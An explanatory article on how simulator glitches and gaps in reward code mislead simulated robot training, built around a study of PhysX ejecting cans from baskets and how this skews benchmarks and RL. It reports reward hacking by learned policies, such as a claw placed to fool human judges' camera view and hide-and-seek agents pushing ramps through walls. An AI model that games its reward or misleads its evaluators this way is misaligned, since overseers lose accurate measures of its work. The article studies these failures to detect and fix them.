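# Misleading Rewards from Hidden Events in Simulated Robot Training

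## How a simulated robot is rewarded

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy chooses actions, a reward function gives what happens next a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total score. A robot may need millions of attempts to learn anything this way, and real robots are slow and break, so researchers run most attempts in a physics simulator. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a paper on NVIDIA's framework for this kind of training, reports a grasping task that ran in 16,384 parallel environments on eight graphics processors, at over 900,000 decisions per second.

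A simulator also makes rewards easy to write because, unlike a real kitchen, it holds the position of every object in memory. The reward for putting a cup on a shelf can be a few lines of code that read those positions and do some arithmetic. But the resulting number can be misleading for reasons that have little to do with the robot's skill. The simulator may produce an event that could not happen in the real world, the code may fail to register an event that did happen in the simulation, or the code may correctly penalise the robot for something that none of its sensors can detect.

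### One policy step

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. The simulator stores the scene as a *state*, which consists of the positions, velocities and contacts of all bodies at one moment. The policy has just output an action, such as a target angle for each joint.

The simulator advances in *physics steps* of a few milliseconds and applies each of the policy's actions for several steps in a row. Together, these steps make up one *policy step*. In an example from the configuration notes of mjlab, a robot-learning library for the physics engine MuJoCo, a policy step contains ten physics steps of 2 ms each, so the policy acts fifty times a second. Benchmarks for robot arms can use longer steps. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes physics steps of 2 to 4 ms, with tens of them per action.

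Each physics step begins with collision detection. The engine compares the collision shapes of the bodies and lists the pairs that touch or overlap. A contact solver then works out the forces between them. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, gives the equation of motion as

$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

where $M$ is the inertia of the bodies, $\dot{v}$ their acceleration, $c$ the effect of gravity and rotation, $\tau$ the force from motors and other applied loads, and $f$ the contact and other constraint forces, which the matrix $J^T$ converts into joint coordinates. The contact forces are the hard part. Once the solver has them, the acceleration follows, and the engine integrates it over a few milliseconds to get new velocities and positions.

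Physics engines approximate $f$ in different ways. According to Zhou and colleagues, MuJoCo lets bodies overlap a little and eases them apart over several physics steps, while NVIDIA's PhysX pushes them apart within a single step, up to a speed limit that the user can set. MuJoCo's developers call hard and soft contact models "different approximations to physical reality".

After the last physics step, the program in the pseudocode of *Isaac Lab* checks whether the episode is over, computes the reward, resets any environment that has finished, and then computes the observation. Textbook diagrams, by contrast, usually show the robot observing the new state and receiving its reward together. An episode *terminates* when the task itself ends, for instance with a fall, and the program *truncates* it when a time limit or an error cuts it short. In both cases, the policy never observes the state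 that the episode's last reward describes, because the observation returned with that reward comes from the next episode.

This loop can also contain small timing mismatches. MuJoCo's *Simulation* chapter warns that contacts read between two calls of the step function are out of date by one physics step. Reward code that runs at that point combines the cup's new position with its old contacts. The 2 ms difference rarely matters for a cup at rest, but it can for an impact. If the code reads contacts only once per policy step, a knock that lasts one physics step out of ten has about a one in ten chance of being detected, unless a buffer keeps a history. MuJoCo also resets the simulation automatically when any value becomes invalid or too large. Reward code that doesn't handle this would score the sudden return of the arm and cup to their reference pose as if the robot had caused it.

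### Three partial views of one cup

The policy receives an *observation*, which is part of the state, often with noise added. For the arm, this might be its joint angles and a camera's estimate of the cup's position, which is off by about a centimetre. Suppose the arm has no touch sensor on its elbow.

The reward code can read the simulator's memory, so it can use the exact position of the cup and the *contact report*, the simulator's list of which bodies touch and with what force. But it uses only the variables that a programmer wrote into it. Suppose those are the distance from cup to shelf, the force between gripper and cup, and the cup's height. If the robot's elbow knocks over a bottle, the simulator's state includes the bottle's fall, but the reward calculation does not.

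The designer wants a cup standing on a shelf in an otherwise undisturbed kitchen, and usually checks this by watching a video. The video is also a partial view. It shows the visible surfaces of objects, while the engine computes with separate collision shapes. In a tutorial in *Physics*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its simulator Isaac Sim, a cube falls towards the hole of a large ring and comes to rest on top of the hole, because the engine by default replaces the ring with a convex shape that has no hole. The same page describes a simulation with 120 physics steps and 60 video frames per second, so half the steps never appear on screen.

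Camera angle can also mislead the people judging a robot. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a 2017 experiment in which people judged from a single viewpoint whether a simulated claw had grasped an object. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers addressed this by adding visual cues for depth.

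Some training programs separate these views explicitly. In LeggedGym-Ex, a codebase for training walking robots, the step function in *legged_robot.py* returns the policy's observation and, optionally, a second "privileged" observation. *Privileged information* is simulator state that helps during training but that the finished robot will not have. Engineers often feed it to the critic, an auxiliary network that estimates future reward and is discarded after training. Almost every simulated task also uses privileged information to compute the reward, and the finished robot does not run the reward code.

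### False, unreported and unsensed events

The field has no settled names for the three faults, so working labels will have to do.

A *false event* is one that happens in the simulator but would not happen in the real world. For example, the arm might swing the cup down so hard that it passes through a thin shelf. NVIDIA's tutorial demonstrates this with a falling cube that is above a platform at one physics step and below it at the next, without the engine registering a collision. A setting that checks for collisions along each object's path between steps prevents this. The solver can also make the opposite error and eject an object that the robot has placed correctly.

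An *unreported event* is an event that happens in the simulator but does not reach the coded reward. Suppose the arm holds a sponge instead of a cup, and the reward includes a penalty for squeezing too hard. According to NVIDIA, PhysX does not support contact reports for deformable bodies, so a penalty that depends on those reports will stay at zero however hard the gripper squeezes. Faults have also caused contact forces on rigid bodies to read zero.

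An *unsensed event* is one that the reward scores correctly but that leaves no trace in the robot's observations. The elbow's contact with the bottle becomes an example once the designer adds a penalty for elbow contacts. The code deducts a point at the right moment, but the observations contain nothing the policy could connect to the deduction.

Whether a knock is unreported or unsensed depends on the reward program and the robot's sensors. If the program reads only gripper contacts, a knock by the elbow is unreported. If the program also penalizes elbow contacts but the robot has no sensor there, the knock is unsensed. Adding a touch sensor to the elbow then makes the knock an ordinary mistake from which the robot can learn.

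One incident can also be of two kinds. Suppose the cup falls through the shelf and the *success check*, the scripted test for whether an episode counts as solved, compares only horizontal positions. The fall is then both false and unreported, and the robot gets full reward for a cup on the floor. If the code deducts reward for the fall but the cup dropped out of the camera's view, the fall is false and unsensed. An event can't be both unreported and unsensed, because it counts as unsensed only if it affects the reward.

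### When an error changes what the robot learns

Write $r_t$ for the *intended reward* at policy step $t$, the number the designer would have given with full knowledge of the simulated scene, and $c_t$ for the *coded reward*, the number the program computes. Their difference is the error $e_t$:

$$c_t = r_t + e_t$$

Training does not look at single rewards. It tries to raise the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, in which a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 discounts each reward once for every step that passes before it. Averaged over the episodes that a policy $\pi$ produces, the coded return $J_c$ splits into the intended return $J_r$ and the expected discounted sum of errors $D$:

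$$J_c(\pi) = J_r(\pi) + D(\pi), \qquad D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t e_t\Big]$$

Now take two policies, and let A be better than B by the intended return. Training will nevertheless prefer B exactly when

$$D(B) - D(A) > J_r(A) - J_r(B)$$

that is, when B gains more from errors than A leads by on merit.

In an invented example without discounting, a careful route to the shelf earns 8 points and touches nothing, while a fast route earns 10 points but the robot's elbow strikes five objects on the way. The designer wants to deduct 1 point per strike, so the intended returns are 8 and 5, and the careful route leads by 3. If the code registers no elbow contacts, the missing penalty $D$ is 0 for the careful route and 5 for the fast one. That difference exceeds the careful route's lead, so the robot learns the fast route. If the fast route struck only one object, it would be the better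 policy by the designer's own standard (9 against 8), and the missing penalty would not change which route the robot learns.

Small errors matter if they recur. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 at every step of a long episode adds up to one point, whereas a single one-point error a hundred steps in counts for only about 0.37.

An error with the same $D$ for every policy does not change the policies' ranking. A constant bonus on each step is such an error if all episodes run equally long. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by a positive factor and a constant, but for robots this also requires episodes of equal length. If some episodes end early, a positive constant per step favours policies that stay in the episode longer, and a negative one favours policies that leave it sooner.

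Even a neutral error can make policies harder to compare, because it adds noise. Suppose a glitch randomly hits one episode in twenty, whatever the policy does, and subtracts 10 points. Every policy loses half a point on average, so their ranking doesn't change. But the glitch gives each policy's return a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and it takes about forty episodes of each policy to bring the standard error of the comparison down to half a point. Forty episodes are easy to run with thousands of parallel environments, but if someone compares two policies on twenty episodes each, the noise can hide a real difference of half a point.

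Other definitions are similar to this one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) takes the same difference between coded and true reward and averages its absolute value over the situations a policy visits. This measures how wrong the reward is, but not whether the error favours one policy over another. A large error that all policies share gives a bad score without changing their order, while a modest error on B's shortcut can change the ranking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) is closer to the ranking condition, since it calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's preference order.

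The ranking condition is also limited because it compares finished policies and leaves out how training gets to them. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model of language-model training that some reward errors are harmless and that others speed up learning, for example by under-rewarding a mediocre answer on which training would otherwise stall. One of their harmless cases is an error on outputs that the untrained policy almost never produces. This gives little reason to think that rare simulator glitches are harmless for a robot policy that explores for millions of steps. Their setting has single decisions and no physics, and the guarantee requires those outputs' starting probability to shrink exponentially with the length of training.

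### When the motion itself is wrong

So far we have considered only errors in the score and taken the motion as given. False events break that assumption because they change what happens next. If the solver throws the cup off the shelf, the code may correctly record that the cup is on the floor. The error $e_t$ is then zero at every step, and so is $D$, but the robot has lost its reward for a good placement.

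The comparison therefore needs two simulators: the actual one, $S$, and a faithful one, $F$, in which the false event does not occur. Let $M(\pi)$ be the amount by which the policy's intended return differs between them, $J_r^S(\pi) - J_r^F(\pi)$. Then

$$J_c^S(\pi) = J_r^F(\pi) + M(\pi) + D(\pi)$$

and the ranking condition holds as before, with $M + D$ in place of $D$ and A's lead measured in the faithful simulator.

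Suppose that policy A places the cup close to the wall of a container and would succeed in 95% of episodes under faithful physics, but a solver fault throws out one in five of its successful placements. Policy B keeps well away from the wall, succeeds in 85% of episodes and never triggers the fault. In the actual simulator, A scores 76% and B scores 85%. Training will move towards B, and a benchmark will rank B first, even though the reward code contains no mistakes. No simulator is perfectly faithful, but people can run the same simulator again with only that fault removed and compare the results.

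### What the robot cannot observe

An unsensed event limits the choice of policies even when the motion and the score are both right, so that $M$ and $D$ are both zero. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the policy receives the full state, and that the state and the action together determine the probabilities of what comes next. A *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a rule that turns each state into an observation, possibly a noisy one, and the policy receives only that observation. The policy has to treat two states with the same observation alike unless it can use a memory of earlier observations to distinguish them.

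Suppose a bottle stands in the path of the arm's elbow in one episode out of five. The robot loses 1 point for hitting the bottle and 0.3 points for making a detour. A robot that could sense the bottle would make the detour only when needed, losing an average of 0.06 points per episode. A robot that cannot sense it can either always go straight, losing an average of 0.2, or always make the detour, losing 0.3. It will learn to go straight and hit the bottle every time there is one. If the penalty for hitting the bottle is doubled, going straight loses an average of 0.4 points, so the robot will make the detour in every episode, including the four in five with no bottle. No size of penalty will teach it to make the detour only when the bottle is there, as the designer intended.

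### The place of hidden events in reward misspecification

*Reward misspecification* is the general name for a gap between the reward that a designer codes and the one the designer wants. *Reward hacking* is what follows when a policy learns to profit from the gap. An early systematic study came from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, who built nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings (road traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game), trained policies on them and measured the true reward. They sorted the faults into three types:

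- *Misweighting*: the coded reward has the right ingredients in the wrong proportions. A traffic controller might care about both travel time and hard acceleration, and penalise acceleration too little.
- *Wrong ontology*: the coded reward uses a different quantity to stand for the same concept, such as average speed in place of average commuting time.
- *Wrong scope*: the coded reward measures the right quantity over too small an area or time, such as speed on the motorways only, which pushes congestion into side streets.

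Five of the nine faulty rewards led to a drop in true reward: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological faults and the single fault of scope. Nine hand-made cases cannot show how often each type of fault causes such a drop. The traffic experiment shows how a fault can do no harm until policies get larger. When the reward measured average speed instead of commuting time, small policies let a car merge onto the motorway. Larger ones learned to stop it permanently on the slip road, which kept the average speed high but stranded its passengers.

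Unreported events fit this scheme fairly well. A reward based on contacts at the gripper but not the elbow has the wrong scope, and one that uses contact force to stand for damage has a doubtful ontology. False events do not fit, because the three types cover differences between reward functions, not faults in the simulated world. Pan and colleagues encountered a false event in their Atari game, where they rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some policies found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on, which earned a high reward. They reported the bug in passing, and none of the three types describes it. In their epidemic setting, the policy received test results but not the true number of infections. This partial observability is also outside the classification.

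More recent work has tended to propose new divisions instead of amending these three. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a fault they do not include, which is confusing reward with value. For example, a designer might reward the arm for holding the cup, although holding it is valuable only because it leads to a cup on the shelf. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) has six categories, including one for exploiting bugs in the environment.

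The most useful division for simulated robots comes from Dharna and colleagues, who separate flawed reward signals from environments with glitches or missing constraints, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. A flawed signal usually calls for a new reward, while a faulty environment usually needs to be fixed itself. Unreported events are mostly signal flaws, and false events are mostly environment flaws. Unsensed events fit neither category, because changing a correct penalty or sound physics will not help a robot that lacks the sensor.

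## A correctly placed object thrown out by the simulator

A robot can lose its reward because of a false event even when the policy and the reward code have both worked correctly. Zhou and colleagues recorded a case in RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of fifty simulated tasks for two-armed robots. LingBot-VA, a robot policy that predicts future video together with its actions, puts a can in a basket and lets go. The can drifts at 0.2 m/s. One physics step (4 ms) later, it is moving at 22 m/s, although no part of the robot is touching it. It flies out of the basket, and the success check records a failure.

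The can weighs 10 g, so it has gained about 2.4 joules with no physical source. The launch happens between two camera frames, so video doesn't explain it, and the success check doesn't distinguish a can thrown out by the solver from one the robot dropped on the floor. To find out what happened, Zhou and colleagues wrote SimuGuard, a plugin that records each body's motion and contacts at every physics step.

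### A false overlap of two centimetres

The problem starts with the basket's collision shape. PhysX, the physics engine under RoboTwin, computes these contacts between convex shapes, and a basket is hollow, so its collision shape has to be built from several convex pieces. RoboTwin's basket has 54 pieces and the can has 22. PhysX detects contacts for each piece separately, as documented in NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations*. Thin walls require small pieces, and the one involved here measured 12 by 20 by 15 mm.

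For each nearby pair of pieces, PhysX searches for their closest points with the Gilbert-Johnson-Keerthi (GJK) algorithm. GJK subtracts points of one shape from points of the other, so the distance between the shapes equals the distance from the resulting set of points to the origin. It then searches that set for the point nearest the origin, using a simplex (a point, segment, triangle or tetrahedron). Each round adds a corner to the simplex and keeps only the part nearest the origin.

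A triangle with almost no area causes numerical trouble, so the code discards it. PhysX 5.3.1, the version that RoboTwin uses, discards a triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$ when

$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23} \approx 1.19 \times 10^{-7}$$

with lengths in metres. The cross product has twice the triangle's area as its length, so this is a fixed limit on area that takes no account of how big the objects are. A right-angled triangle with legs of 1.8 cm gives $0.018^4 \approx 1.05 \times 10^{-7}$ and fails the test, though there is nothing wrong with it. Small pieces of a basket wall produce triangles like that.

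Once the code has discarded a good triangle, it falls back to a line segment and the search stalls. It then exits through a code path that returns the wrong points and skips the check on whether the pieces are close enough to touch. In the can episode, the two pieces were 21.1 mm apart and the routine returned 26.95 mm. The next stage builds contacts from the faces that hold the two returned points. Because one of those points lies inside its piece or on the far side, the code picks a face that points the wrong way. Measured from that face, the gap becomes an overlap as deep as the gap plus the piece's thickness. PhysX therefore reported a 27.5 mm overlap between two pieces that weren't touching.

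The contact solver then removes the whole overlap within the step. Across 99 recorded events on the can task, the median false overlap was 21.5 mm. Clearing that distance in 4 ms requires a speed of 5.4 m/s, not far from the 4.36 m/s change in the can's velocity. The same calculation gives only about 7 m/s for the 27.5 mm overlap, so it explains a typical ejection better than the opening one, which was at the violent end of the range.

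The evidence for this cause is strong because changing one constant removed the false contacts. Zhou and colleagues ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on the recorded positions, and version 5.3.1 reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. With the threshold changed to version 5.4.0's value of $2^{-46}$, the same code produced none of them, and four genuine overlaps kept their depth.

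NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* already covers part of this problem. Under the heading "Overlapping objects explode", it warns that bodies that overlap when created may fly apart because the engine tries to separate them in a single step. It recommends lowering PhysX's cap on this separation speed, known as the *depenetration velocity*. Zhou and colleagues add that objects can fly apart even when they don't overlap, and that these explosions determine benchmark scores.

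### How PhysX and MuJoCo remove an overlap

Zhou and colleagues measured how quickly PhysX and MuJoCo separate overlapping objects by placing the can in the basket at 300 poses, without a robot. Both engines used the same shapes, masses and 4 ms step. The can counted as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and travelled at least 4 cm.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed | Time to remove the overlap |
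|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, depenetration capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, depenetration capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, default (time constant 20 ms) | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 38.6 ms |
| MuJoCo, time constant 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 10.6 ms |

MuJoCo's default contacts behave like a damped spring and take about ten physics steps to do what PhysX does in one. Much of the difference comes from settings, though. MuJoCo with a stiffer contact throws nearly half the cans, and PhysX with a tight enough cap throws none. The result also depends on how deep the can starts. When the researchers pushed it straight down into the basket floor, PhysX pushed it back out gently from a depth of 10 mm but at 4.2 m/s from 20 mm.

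Raising the number of solver iterations, a common first response to unstable physics, left the share of cans thrown at 90% and nearly doubled their exit speed, to 16.8 m/s. NVIDIA suggests that more velocity iterations may help, but this test also raised the position iterations, so it doesn't show whether that advice works.

The 300 poses started from real overlaps, so the test compares how engines remove overlaps and can't rule out false ones. MuJoCo sometimes reports a false overlap. In one episode of LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, the engine reported a mug 243 mm deep in part of a microwave, while its own distance query gave 1.4 mm. The mug left the gripper at 1.57 m/s and the episode failed.

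### How often ejections coincide with failures

SimuGuard's detector checks for objects whose velocity changes by at least 0.35 m/s in a single 4 ms step. The object must also be moving at over 0.5 m/s, have touched something within the previous 40 ms, and then travel at least 4 cm. The detector compares the object's speed with free fall from the same height and discards events that a fall would explain. It also discards events in which the robot moved the object indirectly, for instance by shoving a basket with bread in it. Zhou and colleagues call each remaining event a *contact artifact*.

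On RoboTwin, artifacts cluster in five tasks that put objects into thin-walled containers, three with baskets and two with stacked bowls. The policy LingBot-VA failed 44 of its 260 episodes on these tasks, and 40 of the 44 failures contain an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of its 146 failures contain one. A second policy, HyVLA, failed ten episodes on the same five tasks, and six of those failures contain an artifact.

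RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which are given the exact position of every object, fail in the same way as the neural policies, so clumsy placement by the policies can't be the whole explanation. Before testing a policy in a scene, the benchmark runs a demonstration there and skips the scene if the demonstration fails. On the can task it skipped 22 scenes, and in 16 of them the failed demonstration contains an artifact. With depenetration capped, 13 of those 16 demonstrations pass. Artifacts therefore influenced which scenes the policies were tested in.

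The detector's reliability depends on the benchmark. For the can task, five robotics engineers watched 60 clips without knowing where they came from. They judged the motion physically implausible in 37 of the 40 clips the detector had flagged and in none of the 20 difficult clips it had not. On two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, one of the researchers checked flags alone and found that only 26% and 30% of them, respectively, were real. On RoboLab, a plain speed limit tuned on the human labels scored slightly higher than SimuGuard on F1, which combines precision and recall (41 against 39). The RoboTwin counts look reliable, but elsewhere a flag is only a reason to watch the clip.

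### Rescoring the spoiled episodes

An episode that failed with an ejection might have failed without it. SimuGuard tests this by *replay*, rebuilding the scene and applying the recorded motor commands again with one setting changed. Each replay has to start from the first physics step because PhysX keeps internal contact data that, according to NVIDIA, nobody can currently save and restore. For the scores, Zhou and colleagues capped the ejected object's depenetration velocity at 1 m/s from 0.1 s before the artifact until 0.2 s after it. Each replay matched its recording bit for bit until the cap took effect. The same brief cap changed no outcome in 133 episodes without an artifact, which makes it a fair test.

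In the replay, 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 failures with an artifact became successes, and 10 of its 19 successes with an artifact became failures. An ejected can sometimes lands back in the basket, so the solver probably caused some of the original successes as well as some of the failures. But a success can also become a failure because the replayed robot repeats its old movements without checking where the can is. If the can is now lying somewhere else, a movement that used to help may knock it over.

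Zhou and colleagues compare four ways to score the five tasks:

| Score | Treatment of episodes with an artifact | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Keep the recorded outcome | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay | Use the outcome of the replay | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Exclusion | Drop them | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Closed loop | Run new episodes with the cap always on | 87.1% | 78.4% |

They prefer the replay score because it changes the least. Excluding the spoiled episodes assumes that they were no harder than the rest, and it reverses the ranking of the two policies. Without assumptions about how those episodes would have ended, LingBot-VA's true rate could be anywhere from 75.8% to 98.5%.

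NVIDIA's cap is harmless when applied for 0.3 s, but it can change the task when it stays on for the whole episode. In closed-loop runs with the cap always on, LingBot-VA stacked bowls perfectly, but its success on another basket task fell from 90% to 50%.

Repairing the engine avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues changed the one constant in RoboTwin's copy of PhysX and ran new episodes. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100, compared with 89 in the released engine, and episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to none. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because on the 83 scenes scored in both engines, eight episodes succeeded only after the repair and two only before it, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The results for HyVLA are better evidence. Over 200 further episodes per engine, its successes rose from 179 to 196 and its episodes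 with an artifact fell from 30 to none. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's success rate barely changed (719 of 780 after the repair, 721 before), so the new constant doesn't simply make everything easier.

The repair may also change which policy looks best. Among five models, the released engine ranked HyVLA first, though it came fourth on a real robot. The repaired engine's ranking matched the real one, except for a tie at the top. This is suggestive at most, since the best four models were within four successes of each other in 30 real trials. On RoboDojo, correcting for artifacts did not change the ranking of the eight models.

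The new constant doesn't fix every case. RoboDojo runs PhysX on a graphics processor, where different code detects contacts and also reports false overlaps near thin walls. When Zhou and colleagues restarted one such event on the ordinary processor, the overlap disappeared, but they have not traced the cause. This matters for training because the large parallel runs described earlier use graphics processors. Some ejections also start from a real overlap. In a separate test, a heavy cube landed on a light one, sank 32 mm into it and sent it off at 63 m/s with either constant.

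### Objects embedded in the floor or stuck to the gripper

SimuGuard also found two other kinds of false event. In 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting scenes, objects begin up to 37.7 mm inside the floor or the table. MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.83 m/s, but this hardly affects the score because they come to rest before the policy acts. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 96.2% of episodes that began this way and in 94.8% of the others. A reward that measured how far objects had moved since the first physics step would be affected more, because it would count this movement.

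In RoboLab, objects sometimes stick to a gripper after it opens. In one episode, a drill hangs from a single finger of a fully open gripper, past the edge of the table. Zhou and colleagues flagged episodes in which the object was touching only the fingers half a second after the gripper opened and then moved at least 10 cm with them. They flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes, and in 10 of 20 clips checked by eye, the object really was stuck to the gripper or passing through it. Only five of the 179 episodes were successes, so in the benchmark this fault mostly accompanies failures. In training, however, a reward for lifting would credit the hanging drill as if the robot had grasped it.

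### What ejections could do to training

The study, a preprint, evaluates finished policies, so we can only infer what a policy would learn from being punished for ejections. Researchers do train policies on the same success checks, though. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on twelve RoboTwin 2.0 tasks. An episode earned 1 if it passed the success check and 0 if it didn't, and every action in the episode received that score. On Stack Bowls Two, one of the five container tasks, success rose from 40.6% to 75.8%. After training entirely in simulation, the policy stacked real bowls in 70% of 50 trials, up from 38% before reinforcement learning.

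Any ejections in training didn't stop the policy from learning something that works on real bowls. But the success rates don't separate ejections from ordinary failures, and they don't show how much better the policy would have become in a repaired engine. Ejections were probably infrequent in training. LingBot-VA had an artifact in three of its forty episodes of Stack Bowls Two and in none on the other eleven tasks, though Li and colleagues used a different policy and randomised scenes.

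More recent work varies in the same way. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) also gives a reward of 1 or 0 at the end, on seven RoboTwin tasks that include placing and stacking. *eRLT* (2026) instead deducts a point for every step without success, so an object thrown out at step 100 of 150 could lead to fifty points in deductions. However, LingBot-VA had no artifacts on the three RoboTwin tasks that *eRLT* uses. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) used 5,120 training episodes for each of ten RoboTwin tasks. If 21 in 90 of those ended in failure with an ejection, as LingBot-VA's episodes did on the can task, the training would include nearly 1,200 bad examples per task.

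How much each ejection affects training depends on the method. Li and colleagues run eight attempts at the same scene and score each by how many standard deviations it falls above or below the group's average. They discard groups in which all eight succeed or all eight fail, since there is nothing to compare. If a good policy places the bowl correctly eight times and the solver ejects it once, the group is kept only because of the ejection. The ejected attempt scores about 2.6 standard deviations below average and the other seven about 0.4 above, so the policy learns to avoid whatever it did in the ejected attempt. At the rate of three in forty, nearly half of all groups from a flawless policy would contain at least one ejection. As the policy improves and makes fewer real mistakes, ejections account for a larger share of the failures it learns from.

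Ejections probably don't happen entirely at random. If they did, these lessons would cancel out over many groups and only add noise. Zhou and colleagues took the 21 failed can episodes with an artifact, replayed each up to one second before the first artifact, and let LingBot-VA choose new actions from there in the unrepaired engine. Ten of the 21 then succeeded. Small differences in how the robot finishes the placement seem to matter, and reinforcement learning is good at finding them. The result might be a harmless habit, such as releasing the can further from the wall, or an odd one that only makes sense in PhysX 5.3.1.

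Policies can change their methods under this kind of reward. Li and colleagues found that their policy learned to push a can into place beside a pot, although its demonstrations only showed the can being picked up and set down there. This case didn't involve an ejection, but it shows how readily a policy can switch to another method that the success check accepts.

With a richer reward, a policy might stop placing objects altogether. Take an invented example in which placing the can earns 10 points, a can outside the basket costs 10, and holding the can over the basket until time runs out earns 2 as partial credit. If the solver ejects a correctly placed can with probability $p$, placing it is worth

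$$10(1-p) - 10p = 10 - 20p$$

Hovering earns more than placing once the ejection rate $p$ exceeds 0.4. Without the penalty for a can that ends up outside, placing is worth $10(1-p)$, and hovering earns more only when $p$ exceeds 0.8. The designer added the penalty to discourage dropping, but it also halves the ejection rate at which the robot gives up placing the can. Under a plain reward of 1 or 0, hovering earns nothing, so it can never earn more than placing.

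On the can task, 37 of LingBot-VA's 90 episodes contain an artifact, a rate just over 0.4, but 16 of those still counted as successes. Counting only the 21 that failed would put $p$ at about 0.23, and placing would still be worth 5.4 points on average. At that rate, hovering would score higher only if a designer raised the penalty to about 25.

But this assumes that the robot never misses. Suppose that halfway through training it gets the can into the basket 70% of the time, and a miss also leaves the can outside. In a faithful simulator, an attempt is then worth 4 points on average, twice as much as hovering, so the robot keeps trying and improves. With $p = 0.23$, only 54% of attempts end with the can in the basket, and an attempt is worth about 0.8 points. Hovering is now worth more, and a robot that switches to it gets no more practice at placing. Placing is worth more than hovering only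 above 78% accuracy, compared with 60% in a faithful simulator.

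## Agents that learn to make objects vanish

The robot lost its reward when the can flew out of its basket. A false event can also raise a policy's score, and training then makes the event more common. This has happened in a hide-and-seek game run in a physics engine and in a video game simulated by a neural network. In both, policies learned movements that removed an object that threatened them.

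### Ramps pushed out of a hide-and-seek arena

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The agents are spheres that can move, grab objects and lock them in place. Each arena contains one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes and two ramps. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. After that, every hider gets +1 at each step if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. Neither team earns anything for touching a box or a ramp.

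The first versions of the arena had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run away with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. In captions reproduced by the trade site Packt Hub, OpenAI wrote that hiders ran endlessly with a box "in rare cases", when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. The wall and the box may be the same object, since some of the boxes are elongated, but the two accounts disagree about how often this happened. Baker and colleagues also saw hiders run off behind boxes in two of the four set-ups where they removed the walls from the game. Both had one agent per team, and training in them got no further than the second of the six stages of strategy that the full game produced.

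OpenAI's researchers responded by putting walls around the arena and adding a penalty to the reward. According to both the paper and OpenAI's post about the project, the agents themselves receive −10 if they go outside a square 18 metres across. Hiding earns at most 1 point per step, so running away is no longer worthwhile.

After about 100 million episodes, the seekers learned to push a ramp against the hiders' shelter and jump in. The hiders then learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena beforehand and lock them there, which is a fair defence. But some hiders removed ramps from the arena altogether. Dharna and colleagues explain that a ramp pushed into a corner at just the right angle went through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. MuJoCo's soft contacts may have made this possible, though this is a guess. Baker and colleagues say only generally that agents exploited inaccuracies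 in the physics, and they don't count the cases.

The penalty did nothing to prevent this. A hider's coded reward after the preparation phase is roughly

$$c_t = v_t - 10\,o_t$$

where $v_t$ is +1 or −1 depending on whether the team is hidden, and $o_t$ is 1 if the hider itself is outside the square and 0 otherwise. The ramp's position does not appear in the formula. When a ramp goes through the wall, $o_t$ stays at 0, while $v_t$ tends to improve because the seekers have lost their way in. The ramp's exit is therefore false, since a solid wall would have stopped it, and also unreported.

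A fine for lost ramps can fail if it is too small or charged at the wrong time. Suppose a seeker with a ramp would get into the shelter halfway through the 144 scoring steps and keep the hiders in view from then on. Removing the ramp would then gain each hider 2 points per step for 72 steps, or 144 points, so a single fine of 10 would hardly matter. The hiders also deal with the ramps during the preparation phase, when all rewards are zero, so a fine charged only at the moment of crossing might never be charged. A fine charged at every step, based on the ramp's current position, avoids both problems.

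In a second, simpler arena, Baker and colleagues penalized agents for taking objects out of the arena as well as for leaving it themselves. The hiders learned to pull the ramp into their own room before blocking the doors, which kept it from the seekers without incurring the penalty.

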